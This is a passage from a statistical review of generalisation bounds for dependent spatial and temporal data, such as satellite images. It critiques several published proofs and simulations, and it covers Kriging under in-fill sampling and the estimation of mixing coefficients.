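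where Π(2N) is the largest number of ways in which the class can label 2N points. This is the standard VC bound for independent data. Lauer states explicitly that the risk is marginal, an average over all the paths the process could have taken. He prefers it to conditional risk for applications such as modelling a dynamical system, which someone may reset between training and use.

The patch is a counterexample to this theorem. Suppose a fair coin decides the common label of the 400 pixels, and the class contains two classifiers, one that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1. Both classifiers have a risk of ½, and one of them always has a training error of 0. Since Π = 2, the theorem bounds that classifier's risk by 0.30 with 95% confidence, but the bound fails whichever way the coin lands.

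The mistake is in the use of random signs. Lauer validly compares the training losses Lᵢ with losses L′ᵢ on a second sample, whose points are independent of one another. He then multiplies each difference L′ᵢ − Lᵢ by a random sign, arguing that each difference has a symmetric distribution, but this requires the *joint* distribution of the differences to stay the same when any of them change sign. In the patch, all the training losses agree, so the average difference is close to +½ or −½, whereas with random signs it is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.035.

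Lauer's Rademacher bounds have the same flaw, and they also rely on a version of McDiarmid's inequality that supposedly holds for dependent data with no loss. Changing one of the 400 pixels changes the training error by 1/400, so this version gives a probability below 10⁻⁵⁵ that the training error exceeds its mean by more than 0.4. For either constant classifier, the true probability is ½. The proof applies the Azuma inequality to the changes in the expected training error as the observations appear, and it assumes each change is at most 1/400. But the first pixel determines the other 399 and so changes the expectation by ½. A correct version has to include each observation's influence on the later ones, as bounds based on Dobrushin's condition do.

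### PAC-Bayes bounds and infinite classes

Even for conditional risk, a finite VC dimension is not enough for a bound to cover every predictor in an infinite class. Consider classifiers that label a pixel +1 if its brightness is at least some threshold between 0 and 1, a class with VC dimension 1. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, the first pixel has brightness ½, and each later pixel falls in the middle of the interval of thresholds that classify all earlier pixels correctly. Every threshold then has a conditional risk of ½ at every step, yet some threshold always has a training error of 0. Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari replaced the VC dimension with *sequential* measures of complexity, which allow each point to depend on the earlier ones and are infinite for thresholds.

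Another way to handle infinite classes is to use *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which Ralaivola and colleagues applied to dependency graphs. These bounds replace the number of predictors with KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the distribution Q, chosen after seeing the data, is from the distribution P, fixed in advance. They combine just as easily with the martingale argument.

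The proof uses a general inequality: for any function h,

E_Q[h(f)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp h(f)].

Let h(f) = λN(R̄(f) − R̂(f)) − Nλ²/8, with λ > 0 fixed in advance. The martingale argument shows that exp h(f) has expectation at most 1 for every f, and therefore also on average over P. By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp h(f)] is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows that, for all Q at once,

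R̄(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(λN) + λ/8.

*Information on trajectories* (2026) gives a more general form of this inequality. In the threshold example, with P uniform between 0 and 1, the thresholds that have made no mistakes after N steps fill an interval of length 2⁻ᴺ. If Q is uniform on that interval, KL(Q‖P) = N log 2, and the best λ bounds the gap by about 0.59. The true gap is ½, so any valid bound would be useless here. The bound depends heavily on P. For a deep network, *Information on trajectories* obtains a vacuous bound with an uninformed P and a tight one with P centred on pretrained weights.

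### An online game on a graph

Abélès and colleagues bound the marginal risk, so they need an assumption about dependence. They place the observations on the vertices of a graph and assume that, for every predictor f and vertex v,

E[ R(f) − L_v(f) | all observations at graph distance d or more ] ≤ φ_d,

where φ_d decreases as d grows. Knowledge of distant observations may thus reveal only a little about whether f will do unusually well at v. The condition has to hold for every possible set of distant values, however extreme. A weakly interacting Ising model satisfies it, but a Gaussian field with exponential correlation doesn't, just as it fails Dobrushin's condition.

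The proof turns generalisation into a game, following an idea that Gábor Lugosi and Gergely Neu introduced in 2023. In each round t, a player chooses a distribution π_t over predictors and then sees observation t. The player's gain is the average under π_t of R(f) − L_t(f), so the player profits from predictors that look better than they are. The *regret* against Q is the total gain from playing Q in every round minus the player's actual gain. Rearranging this definition gives

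R(Q) − R̂(Q) = (regret against Q)/N + (player's total gain)/N.

The game cannot actually be played, since R is unknown, but the proof requires only that a good strategy exists. One known strategy has a regret of at most √(N(3KL(Q‖P) + 9)) for every Q, whatever the data. With independent data, the player's gains form a martingale difference sequence, because the player chooses π_t without any information about observation t. The Azuma inequality then bounds the total gain.

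With dependent data, the player can exploit nearby observations. In the patch, the first pixel shows which classifiers will do well by chance on the other 399. *Generalization Bounds for Mixing Processes via Delayed Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2025) prevents this in time series by showing the player each observation only after a delay of some steps. On a graph, Abélès and colleagues forbid the player to use observations closer than d to the current vertex, which limits the expected gain per round to at most φ_d.

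The delay increases the regret. Suppose we divide the vertices into K groups, with the vertices in each group at least d apart, and let a separate copy of the player handle each group. Each copy plays about N/K rounds, so the total regret is at most K√((N/K)(3KL + 9)), or √K times the original. The final bound, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q at once, is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + φ_d + ( √(3KL(Q‖P) + 9) + √(½ log(1/δ)) ) · √(K/N).

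The separate copies also repair a gap in the proof. The paper's general theorem allows any strategy that ignores nearby observations. The player's gain at a distant vertex v′ may therefore depend on observations right next to v, since these can be far from v′, and the proof does not account for this. The problem disappears if each copy uses only the observations in its own group.

In a time series, K = d. On a square grid, where graph distance counts horizontal and vertical steps, K is about d²/2. If φ_d = exp(−d/τ) on the grid, a delay proportional to τ log N gives a rate of τ√(KL/N), ignoring logarithms. For an n × n image, this rate is τ√(KL)/n, which has the same form as Young's rate.

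For the image with a million pixels, with τ = 20, a thousand predictors and 95% confidence, the best delay is about 47, which gives 1,105 groups and bounds the gap by 0.32. Thinning gave a bound of 0.40 with a spacing of 146. The delay can be shorter because φ_d enters the bound only once, as a small bias, whereas thinning multiplies β(g) by the number of sites. However, the assumption on φ_d is stronger because it rules out extreme cases that β averages over. To derive their rate, Abélès and colleagues choose a longer delay, about 276 here, which gives a bound above 1.

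Averaging over all the data can be a bad idea. If half of the N observations are independent and the other half all depend on one another, K is N/2 and the bound is useless. Discarding the dependent half would solve the problem, but the analyst would need to know the graph in detail.

### Forecasts in space and time

In a series of satellite images, time provides a natural order. Curato, Furat and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed moving average field guided learning for spatio-temporal data*, assume that each value is a weighted sum of earlier random noise:

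Z_t(x) = ∫∫ g(U, x − ξ, t − s) Λ(dU, dξ, ds).

Here Λ assigns independent amounts of noise to separate regions of space and time, g is a fixed weight function, and U is a random parameter that can change how fast the weights fade. The integral covers only points (s, ξ) with |x − ξ| ≤ c(t − s), so no influence travels faster than c. The noise need not be Gaussian, and a suitable U produces long-range dependence. If the weights are exp(−A(t − s)) for a constant A, the field is a *spatio-temporal Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*.

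To measure dependence, Curato and colleagues order the points by time, then by the first spatial coordinate, then by the second. Their coefficient is

θ(r) = sup |Cov(F, G)| / (max|F| · Lip(G)).

F is any bounded function of the field's values at finitely many points that precede a given point and lie at least r away from it. G is any bounded function of the value at the given point, and Lip(G) is its steepest slope. A field is *θ-lex weakly dependent* if θ(r) tends to zero as r grows.

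This condition avoids two difficulties that exclude Gaussian fields elsewhere. There may be any number of earlier points but only one later point, so weak dependence can't add up along a border. Extreme values also matter little, because a covariance averages over them. For an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with one spatial dimension, θ(r) is at most a constant times exp(−λr), where λ depends on A and c, which the analyst can estimate from the data.

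In return, the predictor must be *Lipschitz*, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. Linear rules and many neural networks satisfy this. The loss is the absolute error, capped at ε. The 0–1 loss of a classifier doesn't qualify, because it jumps at the decision boundary.

Each training example consists of the value at one chosen pixel and the earlier values that could have influenced it. With c = √2 and two past frames, these are 9 pixels in the previous frame and 25 in the one before, or 34 inputs. Examples are a frames apart, so N frames provide m = N/a of them. Curato (2024), in *Mixed moving average field guided learning*, gives the following bound for ε < 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between R(Q) and R̂(Q) is at most

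(1/√m) · [ KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + 3ε²/(2(3 − ε)) + log E_P( 1 + 6(qK_f + 1)√m · exp(3√m) · θ(a − p) ) ],

where q is the number of inputs, p the number of past frames and K_f the Lipschitz constant of the predictor.

The factor exp(3√m) is large, and to offset it Curato recommends a spacing a of more than p + (3√N + log(3√N))/λ. With 2,000 frames, λ = ½ and p = 1, the spacing must exceed 279 frames, which leaves seven examples. A second bound avoids this factor and needs a spacing of only 14 frames for ε = 3, which leaves 142 examples. The gap is then at most (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + λ(a − p))/√m, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. In this form, the bound can hold at most for each sample size separately, because the error of an average multiplied by √m eventually exceeds any constant, by the law of the iterated logarithm. Curato nevertheless presents it as an "any-time" bound, which would hold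 for every sample size simultaneously.

Adding pixels to each frame does not increase the number of examples, m, in either bound, because the extra pixels can only serve as inputs. Curato and colleagues tested the method on data simulated from the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, where its main assumption holds by construction. Bardi, Curato and Proietti (2026), in *Spatio-temporal probabilistic forecast using MMAF-guided learning*, extend the method to neural networks with random weights and keep the same model for the data.

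### Processes that restart

Some processes restart from time to time, as a queue does whenever it empties. Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, use these restarts instead of assuming a rate at which dependence decays. The stretches between restarts, called cycles, are independent and have the same distribution, but observations within a cycle can depend on one another in any way. If a cycle has length Δ and total loss S, then ΔR(f) − S has mean zero and is at most Δ in absolute value.

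For one predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ [ 3√(H log(J/δ)) + 2u(log(J/δ) + 1) + T + M·b(u) ] / D.

R̂(f) is the average loss over the completed cycles, and D is their total length. For a cut-off u chosen by the analyst, H is the sum of the squared lengths of completed cycles no longer than u, and T is the total length of the longer ones. M is the number of cycles, including the unfinished one, and J is about 2 log₂(N/u). The bound is *self-normalised* because the observed H replaces the unknown variance in Bernstein's inequality. Only b(u), the expected contribution of long cycles to the mean length, is unobservable.

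If the analyst reads Young's 2,500 patches one after another, each patch is a cycle of 400 pixels. With u = 400, the bound is 0.16 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.027 from Hoeffding's inequality for 2,500 independent patches. The bound has loose constants but the right scaling, because no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(mean cycle length/N) if the cycle lengths have a little more than a finite variance.

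Banerjee and Alquier also prove a PAC-Bayes version. To choose Q, the analyst minimises the training error plus a multiple of KL(Q‖P), which requires no knowledge of the dependence. Leaving out b(u) matters little if long cycles are exponentially rare. But if the probability of a cycle longer than t falls only like t^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, the omitted term can be as large as the rest of the bound. For Markov chains, one can also estimate the strength of dependence itself, as in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026).

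### What scanning the plane costs

An image has no natural order, and reading it row by row discards much of its information. Suppose Young's patches form a regular 50 × 50 grid. A scan crosses each patch in 20 successive rows and restarts only when it reaches a new row of patches. This gives 50 cycles of 20,000 pixels instead of 2,500 cycles of 400.

Bounds for mixing sequences have the same problem. Keeping the player g rows away from the current pixel requires a delay of about g × n steps, and therefore g × n groups instead of g²/2. In the million-pixel example, the bound of Abélès and colleagues is then above 1 for every g, whereas their bound for the grid is 0.32. The grid version avoids an arbitrary order, but its assumption has to hold given the distant observations in all directions, including those a scan would not yet have reached.

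The Azuma inequality holds for any ordering of the observations, and for a fixed predictor the choice of order makes almost no difference. With a million pixels, the average conditional risk R̄(f) is within 0.0014 of the training error with 95% confidence, whichever order the analyst uses, so it adds little information beyond the training error.

The order matters when the predictions adapt to the data. Suppose an analyst predicts each pixel by copying the value of the nearest pixel already seen, in a field with variance σ² and r = 20. In a row-by-row scan, that pixel is one step away, and the expected squared error is about 0.10σ². If the analyst instead starts with a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the gaps, the expected squared error averages about 0.16σ². Both are correct conditional risks for the same rule and image. Neither measures the error in a region the analyst has not observed,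 where the nearest known pixel may be much farther away.

*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* bounds the risk by the largest training loss, rather than the average, plus a term for how far new data tend to fall from earlier observations and a mixing coefficient. The analyst can compute the distance term from the sample by comparing each observation with those seen more than a chosen number of steps earlier. With this bound, a delay of 100 rows uses up 100,000 of the million pixels instead of dividing the sample size by 100,000. The method works only if the data have a simple, low-dimensional structure and the training error is close to zero. In classification, a single mislabelled pixel raises the largest loss to 1 unless the analyst excludes it as one of a few permitted exceptions.

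## Does denser sampling of a fixed area help?

Most of the bounds above depend on the area of a map measured in correlation ranges, so a finer grid over the same area barely changes them. The Kriging theorem of Siviero and colleagues instead gives a bound on the excess risk that shrinks like 1/√N as a grid in the unit square gets finer. This rate is wrong for a field with a fixed covariance function, because one of the theorem's assumptions about eigenvalues fails as the grid gets finer.

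### An eigenvalue that grows with the grid

The constants in the theorem depend on an upper limit for φ, the largest eigenvalue of the N × N covariance matrix Σ of the training values. φ is the largest value of vᵀΣv over all vectors v of length 1. Setting every entry of v to 1/√N gives

φ ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ = N c̄,

where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between sites i and j, and c̄ is its average over all pairs, including each site paired with itself. As the grid gets finer, c̄ approaches the average covariance between two random points in the square. For the usual covariance functions this is a positive number that does not depend on N. If it is 0.1, then φ is at least 8.1 for 81 sites, 28.9 for 289 sites and 100,000 for a million. The ratio N/φ never exceeds 10.

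An exponential covariance with variance 1 and a range of about 0.16 of the square's side has an average c̄ close to 0.1. For a field with variance 1, 1/c̄ is also the effective sample size for the mean. The tail bounds for covariance estimates contain N/φ in place of a sample size, so the number of independent observations they imply for a map can't exceed the number from the variance calculation. The Kriging bound and the block argument therefore agree once φ is allowed to grow. The bound on the covariance curve gets slightly worse on a finer grid, because φ/N stays constant while log N increases.

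The problem remains even when negative covariances make c̄ zero. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to Nc(0), and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared covariances. The largest eigenvalue is at least the second sum divided by the first, so φ is at least N/c(0) times the average squared covariance, which is always positive.

The mistake comes from the units of distance. Siviero and colleagues put limits on the field's spectral density Φ, which describes how its variance is divided among spatial frequencies. They add up Φ(u + 2πk) over all pairs of whole numbers k, and this sum controls the eigenvalues for a grid with spacing 1. Their grid has spacing Δ = 1/(√N − 1), for which the correct sum is

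(1/Δ²) Σₖ Φ((u + 2πk)/Δ).

The factor 1/Δ² is close to N. Their lemma leaves it out, and so it gives an eigenvalue limit that doesn't depend on N.

A sharper proof could not improve the rate, because the covariance estimate itself does not converge as sampling gets denser. The estimate of c(0) is the average squared value, and in a Gaussian field its variance is twice the squared covariance averaged over all pairs of pixels. For the million-pixel image with r = 20, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 3.5%, and recording more pixels over the same ground does not reduce it. Putter and Young cite a 1996 proof by S. N. Lahiri that the usual nonparametric covariance estimator is inconsistent under in-fill sampling.

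The eigenvalue limit holds if the correlation range shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. But this is growing-domain sampling, because the square gets larger relative to the range while the number of sites per range stays fixed. Another assumption then fails, because the slope of c(h) increases like √N and the theorem's smoothness term, D/(√N − 1), stops shrinking. A grid with a fixed number of sites per range never shows how strongly two points half a grid step apart are correlated. This doesn't matter if the inputs and the target all lie on the training grid, as they do in Verzelen's theorem.

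A mixed scheme satisfies neither assumption with fixed constants but still gives a rate. If the range shrinks like N^(−1/4), the map covers more ranges and each range contains more sites as N grows. The random error and the smoothness error in the covariance curve then both shrink like N^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. The exact formula for excess risk allows this error to be squared, which gives a rate of log N/√N. The input sites have to move closer to the target as the range shrinks, or they soon provide no information about it.

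Siviero and colleagues describe growing-domain and mixed schemes in an appendix on possible extensions. They expect the eigenvalues to be hard to control on irregular grids, but do not discuss whether the limit still holds as a regular grid gets finer.

### The published simulations

Siviero and colleagues also tested their method on simulated Gaussian fields with variance 1. They used training grids of 9 × 9 or 17 × 17 sites and ten randomly chosen input sites, ran each model 100 times, and compared the results with Kriging based on the true covariance. The table gives the mean squared errors for θ = 10, the longest range they tried. The Matérn parameter ν controls how smooth the field is, and ν = ½ gives the exponential covariance. The "Gaussian" covariance, exp(−h²/θ²), produces extremely smooth fields.

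| Covariance | Reaches zero? | Training sites | Error, true covariance | Error, estimated covariance | Standard deviation of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated power law | yes | 81 | 0.800 | 0.839 | 0.257 |
| Truncated power law | yes | 289 | 0.815 | 0.841 | 0.220 |
| Cubic | yes | 81 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.294 |
| Spherical | yes | 81 | 0.809 | 0.846 | 0.199 |
| Gaussian | no | 81 | 0.247 | 0.536 | 1.048 |
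| Gaussian | no | 289 | 0.312 | 1.675 | 12.085 |
| Exponential | no | 81 | 0.439 | 1.481 | 5.393 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | no | 81 | 0.163 | 1.017 | 3.105 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | no | 81 | 0.129 | 2.455 | 18.476 |

As the training grid grew, the gap between the estimated rule and the optimal one fell from 0.039 to 0.026 for the truncated power law but rose from 0.289 to 1.363 for the Gaussian covariance. In the Gaussian case, the estimated rule ended up worse than predicting the mean everywhere, which has an error of 1. Siviero and colleagues write that the experiments clearly show the estimated rule approaching the optimal one as the grid grows, but of these two results only the one for the truncated power law supports that.

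The rise is weak evidence that more data made the results worse. The standard deviation over 100 runs is 12.085, so the mean error of 1.675 has a standard error of 1.2. A single run with an error of about 120, and an average error of 0.46 in the other 99, would produce both the mean and the standard deviation.

Comparing the two grid sizes does not isolate the effect of denser sampling either, because the cut-off probably changed too. The published cut-off for θ = 10 is 0.244 of the square's side, or 10/41, and the test with 81 training sites measured errors on a 41 × 41 grid. The test with 289 sites used a 49 × 49 grid, so the same θ probably gave a cut-off of 10/49, or 0.204. This would explain why the errors under the true covariance also changed, even though that rule does not use the training data.

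Given these ranges, the calculated standard error of the estimated variance for the Gaussian covariance falls only from 35% to 32% on the finer grid. With the same numbers of independent values, it would fall from 16% to 8%. Had the range stayed at 0.244, the standard error would have risen slightly, to 37%, because a coarse grid has a larger share of its sites on the border, where they are less correlated with the rest. For the truncated power law, the standard error falls from 19% to 15%, and part of that improvement also comes from the shorter range.

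The models that did well in the table are the ones that meet the theorem's requirement that the covariance reach zero at a known distance. But the two groups also differ in other ways. At the same θ, the exponential covariance extends much further than the spherical one, so a single map contains fewer independent patches. For the models whose covariance reaches zero, even using the true covariance removes only 19–25% of the variance, so a predictor has less accuracy to lose.

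Near-singular matrices are probably part of the explanation too. With θ = 5 and 289 training sites, increasing the number of input sites from 10 to 60 reduced the error from 0.708 to 0.186 under the true Gaussian covariance, but raised it from 0.745 to 67.8 under the estimated covariance. Closely spaced values of a very smooth field are almost identical, so small errors in the estimated covariances produce huge weights. For the truncated power law, whose fields are much rougher, the error with 60 inputs was 0.797 under the estimated covariance and 0.747 under the true one. More inputs therefore help only if the covariance estimate is accurate enough.

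### What a dense map cannot identify

A better estimator might extract more from a dense map than the average of products does, but for some models no estimator can recover the whole covariance function. Hao Zhang's *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics* (2004) proves this for the Matérn family in up to three dimensions.

The proof compares probability laws, and two laws are *equivalent* if the same events are certain under both. If they are, even a complete, noiseless map cannot show with certainty which law produced it. Zhang shows that two Gaussian fields with mean zero and Matérn covariances of the same smoothness ν are equivalent on a bounded region exactly when they have the same value of σ²α^(2ν), where σ² is the variance and α is the inverse of the range r. For the exponential covariance (ν = 1/2), this quantity is σ²/r, so a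 field with variance 1 and range 20 is equivalent to one with variance 2 and range 40.

No estimator of the range can converge to the truth under both laws. If one did, it would converge to 20 with probability one under the first law, along some subsequence of sample sizes. Because the laws are equivalent, it would also converge to 20 with probability one under the second law, where the true range is 40. The same argument applies to the variance. Under growing-domain sampling, however, both parameters of the exponential model have consistent estimators.

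A dense map does identify the behaviour of the covariance at short distances. For the exponential model, γ(h) is close to σ²h/r when h is small, so the ratio σ²/r can be estimated from pairs of neighbours. In a row 1,000 pixels long with r = 20 and a noiseless reading every tenth of a pixel, the 10,000 differences between successive readings are almost independent, and their average square gives σ²/r with a standard error of about 1.4%. Halving the spacing reduces this to 1%. But even with a continuous record of the row, the maximum likelihood estimate of r has a standard error of about 20%, because the row is only 50 ranges long. Zhang proves that maximum likelihood estimates σ²α^(2ν) consistently for the whole Matérn family when ν is known.

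Measurement noise slows the improvement from denser sampling. *Infill asymptotics for a stochastic process model with measurement error* studies the exponential model on an interval with independent noise added to each reading. Differences between neighbouring readings are then mostly noise, so the analyst has to average over short windows first. A window of length w contains about Nw readings, which leaves noise with variance proportional to 1/(Nw), while the field varies by an amount proportional to w. The two balance when w is about 1/√N, which leaves only about √N useful windows and a relative error of order N^(−1/4). Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as many readings, compared with four times as many without noise.

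Identifiability depends on the form of the model as well as on the sampling. Putter and Young mention the covariance σ² exp(−|x|/r₁ − |y|/r₂), in which the distances along the two axes enter separately, and in-fill data in the plane identify all three of its parameters. The Gaussian covariance is more extreme. Stein and Handcock (1989), in *Some Asymptotic Properties of Kriging When the Covariance Function Is Misspecified*, explain that the law of a process with this covariance is not equivalent to the law under any other covariance function. Its realisations are so smooth that the values on any short segment determine the values along the whole line, which is why Stein and Handcock consider the model physically unrealistic. In principle, then, one could distinguish any two ranges from a perfectly measured map, so the large errors in the simulations reflect the estimator as well as the data.

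### Near-optimal interpolation with the wrong covariance

Interpolating within a densely sampled area doesn't require the parameters that the samples leave undetermined. Stein and Handcock call two covariance functions *compatible* on a region if the mean-zero Gaussian laws they define are equivalent there. In *Asymptotically Efficient Prediction of a Random Field with a Misspecified Covariance Function*, Stein (1988) proved that Kriging with a compatible but wrong covariance is asymptotically as good as Kriging with the right one, provided that the sampling sites accumulate around the target and the optimal error tends to zero.

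Let e be the prediction error of the optimal rule and ẽ that of the rule based on the wrong covariance. Write V for variances under the true covariance and Ṽ for variances under the wrong one. Then

V(e)/V(ẽ) = [V(e)/Ṽ(e)] · [Ṽ(e)/Ṽ(ẽ)] · [Ṽ(ẽ)/V(ẽ)].

The left-hand side is at most 1 because e is optimal under the true covariance, and the middle ratio on the right is at least 1 because ẽ is optimal under the wrong one. The outer ratios tend to 1. Otherwise, the squared errors, suitably scaled, would have different averages under the two laws, and an observer with the complete map could use them to tell the laws apart, which would contradict equivalence. The left-hand side therefore tends to 1 as well. Because the last ratio tends to 1, the error variance the analyst calculates from the wrong covariance is also asymptotically correct.

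The effect is strong even at moderate densities. Suppose a row of noiseless readings has variance 1 and exponential correlation with r = 20, but the analyst assumes variance 2 and r = 40. To predict the value halfway between two neighbouring readings a distance Δ apart, kriging gives each of these two readings the weight 1/(2 cosh(Δ/2r)) and all the others zero weight.

| Spacing Δ | Optimal error | Increase from using the wrong range | Excess of calculated over actual error |
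|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 0.76 | 4.2% | 16% |
| 2 pixels | 0.050 | 0.002% | 0.06% |

When Δ is small compared with the range, halving Δ cuts the relative loss by a factor of about eight. Stein's *Bounds on the Efficiency of Linear Predictions Using an Incorrect Covariance Function* gives a general method for deriving such rates on an interval. His *Uniform Asymptotic Optimality of Linear Predictions of a Random Field* (1990) extended the original result to all linear predictions within a bounded region at once. As Kirchner and Bolin note, these include predictions of any linear quantity with finite variance, such as the field's average over part of the region.

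The weights don't change if the analyst multiplies the whole covariance function by a constant. In the exponential family, any assumed range is compatible with the true covariance after a suitable rescaling, so even a bad guess of the range gives asymptotically optimal predictions. Only the calculated error variance will be wrong, by the same constant factor.

Two covariances with the same slope at the origin are not always compatible. Stein and Handcock consider a process on a line with the triangular covariance 1 − |h|, which is zero beyond a distance of 1. They predict its value at 0 from readings at 1/(N − 1), 2/(N − 1) and so on up to N/(N − 1), just beyond 1. With an unknown constant mean, Kriging gives the nearest reading a weight of 1 and the two farthest readings weights of −½ and ½, however dense the readings become. If the true covariance has the same slope at the origin but reaches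 zero at a distance of 2, the best prediction uses only the nearest reading. Using the original weights then raises the error variance by 25%, and the analyst's calculated variance is 40% too low. The cause is the kink where the triangular covariance reaches zero. Spherical covariances cause a similar problem in three dimensions, so the cut-off that simplifies the Kriging theorem can also produce odd predictions.

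### Estimating and predicting from the same map

Stein's theorem concerns a fixed wrong covariance, whereas an estimated one changes with every new observation. Putter and Young prove a version for estimated covariances, and they let the analyst estimate the covariance from the same readings used for prediction, which the theorem of Siviero and colleagues doesn't cover. If the Gaussian laws with the true and estimated covariances are *contiguous*, the plug-in rule is asymptotically as good as the optimal one. Contiguity is a version of equivalence for sequences of laws. It means that any event whose probability tends to zero under one sequence also has probability tending to zero under the other.

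One can check this condition using the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹(Σ̂ − Σ). The sum of their squares must stay bounded, and none may approach −1. Putter and Young work this out for exponential covariance on a line. Under in-fill sampling, the estimate of σ²/r must be within order 1/√N of the truth, but the estimated range only has to stay between fixed positive limits. Maximum likelihood achieves both. Under growing-domain sampling, the range must also be accurate to order 1/√N, and the data are informative enough to estimate it that accurately.

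Another of their examples adds a small smooth error to the covariance 1 − |h| on the unit interval. To be harmless, an error that changes the slope at the origin has to shrink like 1/√N, but one that leaves the slope unchanged can keep a fixed size, within limits.

These results give no finite-sample rate, and the examples assume parametric models on regular grids. Putter and Young say it is unclear whether a nonparametric covariance estimate can satisfy contiguity. They are suspicious of such estimates, and of parametric models fitted to them, because of Lahiri's inconsistency proof. The proof does not settle the question, though, since an estimate can have the wrong variance and still have the right slope at the origin.

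### Which predictions improve

Denser sampling mainly helps with predictions in the same realisation. Under the conditions above, not knowing the variance or the range makes these predictions almost no worse.

For a new realisation, the benefit of denser sampling depends on how closely spaced the new readings are. If they are dense, the short-distance behaviour learned from the old map is enough for near-optimal interpolation. If there are only ten, scattered across the region as in the simulations, the best weights depend on covariances at long distances. A single training map determines these only roughly, and most of that error remains with a finer grid. Reducing it requires data from a larger area or from more dates. For the million-pixel image, photographing four times the area, or the same area on four independent occasions, reduces the standard error of the estimated variance from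 3.5% to about 1.8%.

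## Can stationarity and the decay of dependence be checked from the data?

Every bound so far contains a constant that describes dependence, such as a correlation range or a mixing coefficient. The theorems assume this constant is known, but an analyst usually has to estimate it from the map in question.

### Fitting a range

The usual method is to fit a curve to the semi-variogram. For each satellite tile, Young sampled about 200,000 pairs of pixels, computed the semi-variogram in bins two pixels wide, and fitted

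γ(h) = b + (s − b)(1 − exp(−h/r)).

The curve levels off at the *sill* s. The *nugget* b is a jump at the origin, caused by measurement noise and by variation over distances shorter than the pixel spacing. Only r enters n²/r², but the nugget also affects the effective sample size. If the nugget makes up half the variance, the correlation between any two different pixels is half as large as it would be without a nugget, and the effective sample size for the mean doubles.

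If the fitted range r is too short by a fraction ε, the apparent sample size n²/r² is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ε)², so an error of 30% doubles it. Young calls the effect of a moderate error "proportional, not catastrophic", which is fair for the width of a confidence interval, since that grows in proportion to r. But the errors are not always moderate. Young's tables contain two separate fits of a global range for six of the tiles. The two fits agree to within about 11% for three tiles but differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for the others, which changes n²/r² by a factor of 2 to 4. The procedure he recommends also uses the practical range, while his tables use r itself, which changes n²/r² by a further factor of nine.

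Sampling more pairs from the same image doesn't help much. In a Gaussian tile of 500 × 500 pixels with r = 20, the estimated sill has a standard error of about 7% even if the analyst uses every pixel. Calculating that standard error also requires knowing r, which is the quantity in doubt.

A semi-variogram cannot detect dependence that extends across the whole image. Suppose thin haze brightens every pixel in a scene by the same random amount. The haze cancels from the difference between any two pixels, so the semi-variogram is the same with or without it. A classifier that relies on brightness may still make far more errors in the next scene, where the haze differs.

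### Losses and features

The bounds need a limit on the dependence between losses, but Young's semi-variograms describe an input feature. He argues that it is safe to use the feature in place of the losses because losses usually decorrelate faster. The substitution is safe if each label is a fixed function of the pixel's features plus independent noise. The features and noise in any region then determine the losses there, so the mixing coefficients of the losses cannot exceed those of the features.

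The argument fails when the labels have spatial structure of their own. The land-cover map that supplies the labels may mislabel whole fields, or the crop may depend on soil moisture that the image doesn't show. The losses can then stay correlated over longer distances than the features. Computing a semi-variogram from a classifier's errors on held-out pixels, as Young suggests for tightening the bound, would also help reveal this problem. But the semi-variogram describes only that classifier, and a uniform bound needs a limit that holds for every classifier in the class.

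Covariance is enough to measure dependence only in some fields. In a Gaussian field, the mean and covariance determine the whole law and therefore every mixing coefficient. In other fields, uncorrelated values can be strongly dependent. For example, multiplying each value of a slowly varying positive field by an independent random sign makes the values uncorrelated, so their semi-variogram is flat from the first pixel onwards and shows no spatial dependence. Their absolute values still vary slowly, so a classifier that fails where the absolute value is large makes its errors in clusters. Young's scene of identical patches is another example, since its covariance is zero beyond r but its random offset creates dependence at every distance.

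### Estimating mixing coefficients from one sequence

A more direct approach is to estimate the mixing coefficients themselves. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) did this for a single stationary time series in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*. The coefficient β(a) compares the entire past with the entire future beyond a gap of a steps. No finite sample contains these, so they replace each with a block of d observations. They build one histogram for the pair of blocks and another for single blocks. Their estimate is half the total absolute difference between the first histogram and the product of the second with itself.

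The estimate has two sources of error. Random variation in the histograms grows with the number of bins, and short blocks miss some of the dependence. For a β-mixing process with smooth densities, McDonald and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to β(a) if the blocks lengthen and the bins shrink slowly enough. If the process is a Markov chain, in which only the last d values affect the next one, a fixed block length is enough and the error is close to order 1/√N.

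This precision falls far short of what thinning requires. Suppose the data are independent, d = 1, and each histogram has ten equally likely bins. Because the estimate cannot be negative, random variation makes it about 3.6/√N on average, or 0.036 for 10,000 observations. In the example with 36 retained pixels, β(g) had to be below 0.0007. Reducing the average estimate to that level would take about 25 million observations.

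The error bound of McDonald and colleagues also contains the term 4μβ(m), where μ is the number of blocks and m is their length. The analyst must therefore already have an upper bound on one coefficient, β(m), to say how accurate the estimate of another is.

Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021) report that they could not verify some of the main claims in that work. In *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, they instead estimate the sums Σα(m) and Σβ(m) over all lags by comparing the frequencies of patterns on ever finer partitions. For every stationary ergodic process, each estimator converges to the true sum, or diverges if that sum is infinite. To estimate individual coefficients, they also assume that the sum is finite.

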